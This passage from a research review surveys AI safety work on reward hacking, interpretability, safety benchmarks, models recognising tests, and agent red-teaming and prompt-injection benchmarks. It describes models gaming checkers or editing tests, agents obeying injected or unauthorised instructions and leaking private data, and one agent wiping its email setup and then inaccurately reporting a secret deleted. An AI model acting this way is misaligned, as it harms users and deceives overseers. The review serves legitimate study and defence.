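| PPO, best adjusted version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One adjustment to PPO rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building to do the work itself. Shared reward removes that incentive, which is one of the main arguments for assistance games.

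Real players needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed similar ones.

The team compared its method only with an imitation stage like the one that precedes RLHF in chatbot training, so these results don't show that assistance games are better than RLHF. They left out full RLHF because people can't easily judge a single move, such as a step to the left. They only proposed a version for language models, in which messages would be the moves, a hidden task description would be the goal, and another language model would play the user. A coding assistant, for example, would earn reward for passing tests the user couldn't see, which would give it an incentive to fix bugs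 the user had missed.

### Reward hacking with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks with checkable answers, spread in 2025. Developers went back to rewards calculated by a program, like the score in the boat-racing game, and this brought back the old problem of agents earning reward without doing the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes agents that exploit a flawed scoring rule, as the boat did, from agents that exploit a bug or gap in the environment. A coding model that wrote a program to recognise the test cases would be exploiting the scoring rule, and one that found a way to edit the tests would be exploiting the environment, though the distinction isn't sharp.

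Reward hacking is hard to measure in ordinary training because the true reward is usually unknown. Two newer papers avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model uses a table to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, which gives a 12-digit answer. The checking program checks only the answer's format and its last pair. If the last input digit is 2 and the table turns 2 into 21, any correctly formatted answer that ends in 21 earns full reward.

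The training method in that experiment learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If every answer passes, correct or not, the model learns nothing from that prompt. So once the model reliably gets the last two digits right, training with the flawed checker can't improve the other ten, and someone has to supply better information, for example by auditing some answers.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) uses models with 4 billion parameters and tasks where a program can calculate the exact reward for both the final answer and the steps leading to it. The study compares models trained with seven faulty checkers, each corrupted at one stage, with models trained on the exact reward. One lenient checker lowered the true reward in every repeated run, significantly in most, and another lenient checker did more damage. The main results cover one type of task and one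 training method, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

The theorem about hackable rewards is a mathematical result, so neither experiment could confirm or refute it. It is still unclear how often training finds the bad policies that the theorem allows. Skalse and colleagues had called for extensive experiments on this question, and the 2026 work is a start, although *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests a newer theory of its own. Both experiments are small enough for a university to run. Ordinary retraining of a model with 4 billion parameters needs about 64 GB of memory, though reinforcement learning needs more.

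### Decline, absorption or division

Learning from comparisons was largely absorbed into work on language models, where it became RLHF. The rest of the field can be described as split between language models and other systems, though often the same people worked on both. The Peking group applied a cost limit to a chatbot and to simulated robots in the same month. Dragan co-wrote a review of RLHF's problems in 2023, a theoretical paper on its deceptive effects in 2024 and a study of Minecraft assistants in 2025.

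The available counts classify the older work inconsistently, so it is harder to judge whether that work declined. A narrow count such as Silva's would probably include Safe RLHF but leave out Safety-Gymnasium. The Peking group would then appear to be new to safety research, and its work on robots would be missing from the count.

Dai and colleagues could retrain Alpaca only because Meta had released the weights of LLaMA, the model it was built on, and they suggested that starting from Llama 2 could improve the results. Lang and colleagues drew their main example of an evaluator who sees too little from ChatGPT. But the formal definition of reward hacking came before both LLaMA and ChatGPT, and the paper that introduced it already applied it to rewards learned from people.

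## Interpretability and evaluation of language models

Before researchers studied how language models work internally, many used saliency maps to explain image classifiers. A saliency map brightens the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, like Goodfellow's attack on the panda picture, but only to show how sensitive the answer is to each pixel. Researchers often judged these maps by eye, so a map that highlighted the bird in a photograph looked like a good explanation.

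### Sanity checks for image explanations

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depended on what the network had learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and made the map again. A map that explained the original answer should change, because random weights contain nothing learned from the data. In the other test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels. It memorised the labels of over 95% of its training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should have differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

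Plain gradient maps passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which throws away negative values while calculating the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training. Two other methods gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the bird after randomisation, but no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the answer and which against it.

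*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the test. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, so the result of a sanity check depends partly on the pictures. The paper also pointed out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like. One way around this problem is to change something inside a network and measure how its answers change, and much language-model research does this.

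### Locating and editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where a language model stores a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. The paper came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT. Its four authors worked at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion, and studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger GPT-J. An Open Philanthropy grant for AI alignment supported three of them, so some safety funding already supported academic research on language models.

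Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

1. In the first run, the model answers normally and the program records all its internal activity.
2. In the second, the program adds random noise to the words "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. In the third, the noise stays, but the program restores one piece of internal activity to its value from the first run.

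If restoring that piece makes "Seattle" likely again, the piece probably carries information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layers' feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, with much less from attention, which moves information between tokens.

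The team then tried to change a fact at that location. They treated part of a feed-forward layer as a memory, a table of weights *W* that turns a key *k* (the subject) into a value *v* (what the model recalls about it). To make the key *k*\* produce a new value *v*\*, they replaced *W* with

*W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / [(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*].

*C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur together. Multiplying the new table by *k*\* gives exactly *v*\*, and the formula changes the other stored pairs as little as possible. The method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing.

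The main test used false statements, for example that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, first for the original wording and then for a paraphrase. The last column shows how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

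| Method | Original wording | Paraphrase | Similar subjects unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits worked best in the middle layers and on the last token of the subject, which agrees with the causal tracing results. This agreement is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation alone, but it doesn't show that each fact is stored in one place. Meng and colleagues guessed that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Each edit also worked in only one direction, so a model that had learned a new fact about the Space Needle would need a second edit to give the matching answer to a question about Seattle. Later editing methods kept the same basic account of where facts are stored, and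 *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) checked it on a two-layer toy model before testing ROME and three of its successors. In the toy model, the earlier feed-forward layer again had the larger effect in causal tracing.

### Sparse autoencoders

Causal tracing requires researchers to choose a question in advance. It is hard to find out what else a model represents by looking at single neurons, each of which is one number in the network's internal activity, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons.

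A network with two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 2, measuring the activity along the three directions gives 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two features are both active with strength 2, the measurements are 1, 1 and −2, so each active feature appears at half its true strength. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

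Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this fact to look for the directions in two small Pythia models, which EleutherAI had released that spring. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that takes in the language model's activity *x* and computes

*c* = max(0, *Mx* + *b*), then *x̂* = *M*ᵀ*c*.

Each row of *M* is a candidate feature, *b* is a set of learned offsets, *c* gives the strength of every feature and *x̂* is an attempt to rebuild *x*. Training lowers

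‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + α × (sum of the strengths in *c*).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity, the second penalises using many features, and α sets the balance between them. A layer's activity in the smaller Pythia model consists of 512 numbers, so an autoencoder with twice as many features would learn 1,024 directions.

To check whether the features meant anything, the team had a language model describe the text that activated each one and then use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one layer scored from −0.11 to 0.57, and the highest-scoring one responded mainly to the number 5. On average, the features scored higher than single neurons, random directions and directions found by two standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank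 in later layers and nearly vanished in the last.

Interventions gave better evidence. Removing one feature that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict "s" next. In another experiment, the model completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where the right name depends on an earlier sentence. Changing its answer took fewer edits to autoencoder features than to components from principal component analysis, a standard method.

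"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" appeared in September 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and was only loosely academic. The paper lists EleutherAI, the training programme MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research as affiliations. It relied on both open and closed models, taking features from downloaded models and using GPT-4 to produce the published descriptions.

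A feature that people can describe isn't necessarily useful. To detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, for example, researchers could train a simple classifier, called a probe, on either the autoencoder's features or the raw activity. If the probe on raw activity works as well, the autoencoder is extra work with no benefit. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) made this kind of comparison on many classification tasks. A poor result would be evidence against using autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against using them to find patterns nobody had thought to look for. The Bonn study of emergent misalignment used features for that kind of discovery, searching web text for whatever activated them.

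Researchers were still trying to fix sparse autoencoders in 2026. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) changes how the autoencoders are trained, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) looks for features in passages of text instead of single tokens. Both cite the 2025 study.

### Refusal

Arditi and colleagues used interpretability to study refusal, a behaviour that safety researchers care about. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), they reported that whether a chat model refuses a request depends largely on one direction in its internal activity. The finding suggests that safety training can change a model in a rather simple way, and it fits the wider worry that anyone with the weights can undo that training.

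*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualified the 2024 result. It compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of vague requests or of tasks beyond the model's ability. Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. To explain this, the study used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to all refusals, plus others that shaped the style of each kind. The 2024 result therefore seems roughly right about what determines whether a model refuses, but too simple as an account of how it refuses.

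### Sharing one large model

Most of these experiments used small models, and academics often studied smaller models than they could download. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded how the largest open model in each scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gives 25%. Among papers published since February 2023, when Meta released LLaMA, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40%. Better open models existed by then, so the paper attributed the lag to the difficulty of running them as well as their earlier scarcity.

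The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is meant to remove that difficulty. Northeastern University (2024) announced in May that NSF had given it $9 million for the project. David Bau, who co-wrote the study of facts, also co-wrote the paper describing the system.

NDIF keeps large models loaded on its own machines. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, such as recording the activity of layer 16 or setting three neurons to a fixed value. A program called NNsight turns the experiment into a graph, which lists the operations and where each one connects to the model, and sends it to NDIF. The server runs the model with these operations inserted and sends back only the values the researcher asked for. Many people can share one copy of the model because none of them has to own or change the stored weights.

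The saving is largest for the biggest models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters among the models it hosts. At two bytes per parameter, that model needs about 810 GB of memory, more than the 640 GB on one of the Center for AI Safety's eight-GPU machines. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says that NDIF runs partly on resources from the national computing pilot. The system provides much of what Bucknall and Trager wanted from structured access, and it also exposes internal activity. However, it works only for models whose developers have already released the weights.

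### Evaluation without an answer key

Image researchers measured a classifier by counting how many pictures in a fixed set it labelled correctly. Early tests of language models were similar and usually measured accuracy on a set of questions. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford broadened this approach in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, published in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Their benchmark, HELM, tested 30 models from 12 organisations. It measured up to seven things on each of 16 core tasks: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency.

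Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core tasks. HELM raised that to 96.0%. It also showed that accuracy alone can mislead. One model from Microsoft and Nvidia answered 72.6% of questions about stories correctly, but only 38.9% after small changes to the wording, such as typing errors. HELM measured robustness to changes that occur in ordinary writing, which is closer to distribution shift than to a deliberate attack.

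HELM cost $38,001 in fees to companies and used about 19,500 GPU-hours for the open models, or about 100 days on one eight-GPU machine. A large university centre could pay for that, but one doctoral student probably could not.

A chatbot's answers are harder to score because most requests have no single correct reply. Two well-known tests therefore rely on preferences. In Chatbot Arena, visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. MT-Bench, the conversation test on which Zephyr did well, has 80 questions with follow-ups, and a language model grades the replies. Both tests can assess open-ended conversations, but voters and graders may reward an answer for being pleasant or clever rather than safe.

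### The growth of safety datasets

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 public text datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models.

| Year | New datasets |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 9 |
| 2021 | 16 |
| 2022 | 17 |
| 2023 | 43 |
| 2024, to December 17 | 59 |

The number of datasets published first rose after GPT-3 and before ChatGPT, but the largest jump came in 2023. Of the 25 datasets published by the end of 2021, 14 tested for social bias, while 13 of those published since August 2023 focused on jailbreaks. As the models changed, the format of the datasets also changed, from sentences with a missing word to questions and instructions like those people type into a chatbot.

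Universities and non-profits created 69 of the datasets without companies and another 45 with them. Stanford contributed to 15, more than any company. Only six datasets consisted of good conversations to train on, while 112 were solely for evaluation. Testing may be more common partly because it can be done through an interface, whereas training requires a model's weights and more computing power.

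The team started with 44 datasets it knew and found others through social media suggestions and citations. The search probably missed some datasets, perhaps older ones more often. It also excluded image datasets, so it shows how quickly language-model evaluation grew but not whether image evaluation shrank.

### Whether safety scores follow capability

If a more capable model scores better on nearly every test, a company can report a higher safety score without having done any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often safety scores rise with general capability. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, and Dan Hendrycks, first author of the 2021 problem list, had the idea for the paper.

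They gave 26 chat models 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one capability score per model. To do this, they found the weighted mix of the 12 results along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. For *n* models without ties it is

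1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed ones −100%. The team arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer.

| Test | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Alignment with preferences | 78.7% |
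| Chatbot Arena | Alignment with preferences | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Robustness to altered text | 65.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Robustness to attack | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks found with gradients | Robustness to attack | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

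For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the alignment tests were hard to tell apart from capability tests. This supports a narrow definition of safety research that leaves out much preference training.

Language models' scores on older robustness tests, which used altered text, rose with capability. Their resistance to jailbreaks did not. Its correlation with capability was near −30%, which is hard to distinguish from zero with only 26 models. Image classifiers showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on naturally difficult photographs had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy, while their robustness to gradient-based attacks had a correlation of −41.8%. Larger models had become better at handling altered text and difficult photographs but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks and gradient-based attacks.

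The misuse result comes from WMDP, which tests for knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. The team reversed the score, so models with more of this knowledge score lower. More capable models generally know more, so a strong negative correlation between capability and the reversed score is almost inevitable. The result does show that this risk grows with capability unless developers act to reduce it.

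A high correlation doesn't prove that a test is invalid. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, an accurate test of this will correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that such a problem will shrink as models improve, so researchers should work on problems that won't. They also suspected that some researchers describe ordinary work as safety research to attract grants, but gave no figures. Members of the team had helped create some of the benchmarks they judged, though the results did not always favor their own work. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge by Hendrycks and others, had a correlation of 82.2%.

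### Models that recognise a test

These scores all predict how a model will behave in use only if it behaves the same way during tests. In 2024, Anthropic noticed that Claude 3 Opus had remarked, unprompted, that it might be taking a test. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that same year that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify alignment tests and their purpose.

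Other studies looked inside open-weight models for signs that they recognized tests, since a model can do so without saying it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at telling tests from ordinary use. This ability followed a power law, meaning that each doubling in model size multiplied the measured ability by about the same factor. If that continues, tests will become less trustworthy for larger models, which are the most important to test.

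*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six models. At the best layer, each probe ranked a random test prompt above a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Zech and colleagues used the same measure for pneumonia, and it has a similar weakness here. Their network could identify the hospital from the X-ray, and a probe may identify a test from its style without finding anything that affects the model's behavior. Test prompts may well have a distinctive style. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 70 were written by hand, usually by the researchers who published them, and very few came from natural conversations.

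To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers have to alter the internal signal for that recognition and see whether the model's answers change, as Meng and colleagues did when studying how models recall facts. Academics depend on reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for the strongest closed models, and these companies measure recognition in different ways. *EvalDetectBench*, published in September 2026, offers a common benchmark for frontier models.

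## Experiments on the risks of language-model agents

Researchers can test a chatbot by examining only what it writes, but to test an agent they must also give it something to act on. They have used simulated tools, working copies of email and banking software and, by 2026, live email accounts. Realistic settings give better evidence about ordinary use, but tests in them are harder to repeat and score.

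### Tools played by a language model

ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues presented in 2023, simulates an agent's tools with a language model. When the agent sends a command to a bank's software, for example, the model writes a reply the software might have given. Researchers can therefore test an agent with tools that nobody has programmed. A language model also grades how useful and safe the agent was. The user in these tests means no harm but leaves something out of the instructions, so the failures are accidents.

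Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explained in *AgentDojo* why tests in which language models simulate the tools and grade the results are better suited to studying accidents than attacks. Planted text that takes control of the agent might also take control of the simulating or grading model. The simulating model can also invent a reply that no real bank would send, so people have to check whether the failures found in these tests are realistic.

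### Working test environments

AgentDojo, from Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, tests prompt injection using tools implemented in code. Its four environments imitate an office, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, then paired every task with every goal in the same environment to produce 629 test cases.

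In one case, the user asks for a summary of the day's appointments while the attacker wants a security code from the user's email. A program checks the agent's answer and the state of the environment to see whether the user got the summary and whether the attacker got the code. The benchmark reports how often the agent completes tasks without an attack, how often it completes them correctly during an attack, and how often attacks succeed.

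| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion) | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

A model can have a low attack success rate simply because it is incompetent. Command R+ failed three-quarters of the ordinary tasks, so it would probably have failed most of the attacker's tasks too. The result for Claude 3 Opus is better evidence of resistance, because the model was nearly as capable as GPT-4o but attacks on it succeeded about a quarter as often.

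*AgentHarm*, by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024), tests agents on requests from users who intend harm. The benchmark came from the security company Gray Swan AI and the government institute UK AISI, and several of its authors also held university posts. It has 110 basic tasks, or 440 with variations, in 11 categories that include fraud, harassment and terrorism. The tasks use harmless imitations of real tools.

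One task for the agent is to order a fake passport. The agent gets partial credit on a harm score for each step it completes, such as writing to the right person, and a separate score records refusals. Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart that measures ordinary ability, here reporting a lost passport to a consulate. The team ran the tests with and without a simple jailbreak originally made for chatbots.

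| Model | Harm score | Refusals | Harm score with jailbreak | Refusals with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 1.1% | 80.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 48.9% | 72.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 78.5% | 56.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 68.7% | 16.7% |

The jailbreak didn't make the agents less competent. On tasks it did not refuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% with the jailbreak, compared with 82% on the harmless versions. The results are weaker evidence of how much damage an agent could do, because the tasks were fairly easy and the simulated tools made them easier still.

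OS-Harm, which Kuntz and colleagues presented in 2025, tests agents that operate a whole computer. *OSGuard* (2026) describes it as covering deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself, but argues that many tasks in benchmarks of this kind make the harmful goal or the attack explicit. *OSGuard*'s own tasks are ordinary requests with no attacker, and the danger comes from how the agent carries them out. It scores both the agent's individual actions and the final state of the computer.

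### What a defence costs

One defence against prompt injection is a classifier that reads everything the tools return and stops the agent if it detects an attack. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated AgentDojo's published GPT-4o results for 76 of the 97 tasks. This table's attack rate without a defence comes from the original study and covers all 97 tasks.

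| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 25.4% | 82.9% |
| Classifier | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Choosing the tools in advance | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The classifier stopped most attacks but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed 32 of the 76 ordinary tasks instead of 51. Suppose a company gives its agent 1,000 tasks and 10 of them contain an attack. At these rates, the classifier would prevent about 4 successful attacks but stop the agent from completing about 250 tasks it would otherwise have finished, or roughly 60 for each attack prevented. That might be worthwhile if an attack could empty a bank account, but not if it could only send a stray message.

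A different defence avoided this drawback. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model chooses the tools the task requires, and the agent can use no others. An agent asked only to summarise emails then can't send any. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that this defence fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. It also fails when the attacker needs only the tools the user's task requires, as in 17% of their test cases.

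CaMeL, a more elaborate defence, keeps the agent's plan separate from untrusted text and checks each use of a tool against security rules. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than choosing the tools in advance, with a comparatively modest drop in the number of tasks completed.

Newer models still face the trade-off between security and usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which resisted more than 90% of AgentDojo-style fixed attacks without any defence. A detector called PIGuard reduced the fixed attacks' success rate to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that *AutoDojo* generated for the test still succeeded 8.2% of the time, so testing only the fixed attacks would have overstated the protection.

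Vague requests can contribute to attacks as well as to the accidents that ToolEmu looks for. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests of an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action most open and in 13.9% when the request was fully specified.

### Public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public red-teaming competition, in which anyone could try to make an AI agent break its rules. Gray Swan held the competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

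*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported on a follow-up with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

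The lower rates in the follow-up don't show that agents had become safer since the first competition, because the scenarios were different, the attacks had to stay hidden, and the organisers calculated success per attempt rather than per session. Participants knew more about the agent's task than a real attacker normally would, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks.

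Even a low rate matters when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At a success rate of 8.5% per attempt, ten attempts give a 59% chance of at least one success. At 0.5%, an attacker needs about 140 attempts for a 50% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert would probably do better than these figures.

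Both studies found at most a weak link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Ren and colleagues likewise found that chatbots' resistance to jailbreaks did not rise with capability.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the follow-up competition ran several times in 2026, and Gray Swan also organised a three-week contest in which entrants attacked production agent software for large prizes. This contest was closer to real use than the earlier ones, which ran in simulated settings.

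### Surveys of products on sale

Academic teams have also surveyed the agents that companies sell. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, found that developers described their agents' capabilities in detail but said little about safety. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, then examined 30 widely used products in more depth, recording 45 kinds of information about each. They relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies and didn't test the agents' behaviour.

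Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. They found no results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four products had a safety document about the agent itself. Evaluations published for the others usually covered the underlying model, though much of an agent's risk comes from its tools, memory and permissions.

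Missing documents don't prove that companies skipped the tests. The team gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The index also favours large, popular products and leaves out agents built solely for programming or another specialised job. The index is good evidence of what outsiders can find out about these products, but much weaker evidence of which ones are safe.

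### Agents with live accounts

In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make working agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools, stored memory and messaging. Each agent could run commands on its own isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server. The agents also had email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

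In one case, a researcher gave someone else's agent a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after trying other methods and getting the researcher's approval, it wiped its local email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website and had to reinstall the email software.

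The agents also obeyed most requests from people who had no authority over them. One handed over a list of 124 emails, and another disclosed a fictional owner's bank details and Social Security number. In five other cases, the agents resisted, for example by refusing to help forge the sender of an email.

The eleven main case studies show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a single counterexample is enough to prove a vulnerability. The agents were also less independent than the set-up suggests. People started most of the agents' actions, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents usually asked for instructions even when told to work alone. The study is therefore stronger evidence about agents that obey the wrong person than about agents that pursue their own goals.

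This study is also an example of researchers changing subject. David Bau, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and Alex Loftus had worked on NNsight, which depends on access to a model's internals, while this study needed only working agents and people willing to probe them.

### What universities can run and see

Academics can afford the fixed benchmarks. In 2024, running all 629 AgentDojo attack cases on GPT-4o cost about $35, and AgentHarm's public test set cost $1 to $4 to run. Limited access was sometimes a greater obstacle than price. Debenedetti and colleagues couldn't study Claude 3 Opus in depth because of strict usage limits, although it was one of the most capable models they tested.

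A university would find it much harder to organise the large competitions alone. The 2025 event had $171,800 in prizes and included models that companies had not yet released. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI were among the sponsors, and the British and American government institutes helped judge the results. Academic and company work overlap here too, since Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon was a senior author of the follow-up study under Gray Swan's name.

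Companies and governments also got most of the records from the follow-up. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and UK AISI and its American counterpart received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen, none of which worked on a closed model. Other researchers could ask the organisers to test a model on a fuller set of 2,679 attacks. Publishing attacks that still work would help criminals, but restricting access leaves most academics unable to study how the successful attacks differed.

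Shapira and colleagues published the full Discord conversations from their experiment. Academics seldom have such records when a commercial agent fails. The index lists known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 products, and outsiders depend on what companies and security researchers disclose about these problems. Even the companies may each have only part of the record, because often one company supplies the model, another builds the agent, and a customer decides what the agent can access.

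### Side effects and safe exploration again

Some of the older theory does appear in research on agents. The agent that wiped its email setup to hide one message is much like the 2016 example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Shapira and colleagues compare the incident to the frame problem, an old puzzle about how a program can represent what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. They also cite the 2017 Off-Switch Game, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which showed why a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences may be more likely to accept correction.

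The incident is also a failure of safe exploration, since the agent tried one workaround after another until it had disabled its own email. Running the agent on a separate machine protected the owner's other files, but not the email setup it had permission to change.

Research on attacks against agents draws much more on image-robustness research. AgentDojo's 74 references include the RobustBench leaderboard and the 2020 study of adaptive attacks led by Tramèr, but not the 2016 problem list or any work on safe reinforcement learning. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't cite the 2016 list either. These omissions make sense because these benchmarks concern people who intend harm, and the 2016 list left attacks to the field of security.

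The older work on side effects could be more useful for accidents. AgentDojo's programs compare the environment before and after a task, but a person writes each check, so it can miss damage that person didn't foresee. The 2016 idea was to compare what a robot does with what would happen if it stood still. That is hard to do in a real office, but researchers can copy an agent's virtual machine, leave the copy idle and list every difference between the two at the end. They would still have to decide which differences the user would mind.
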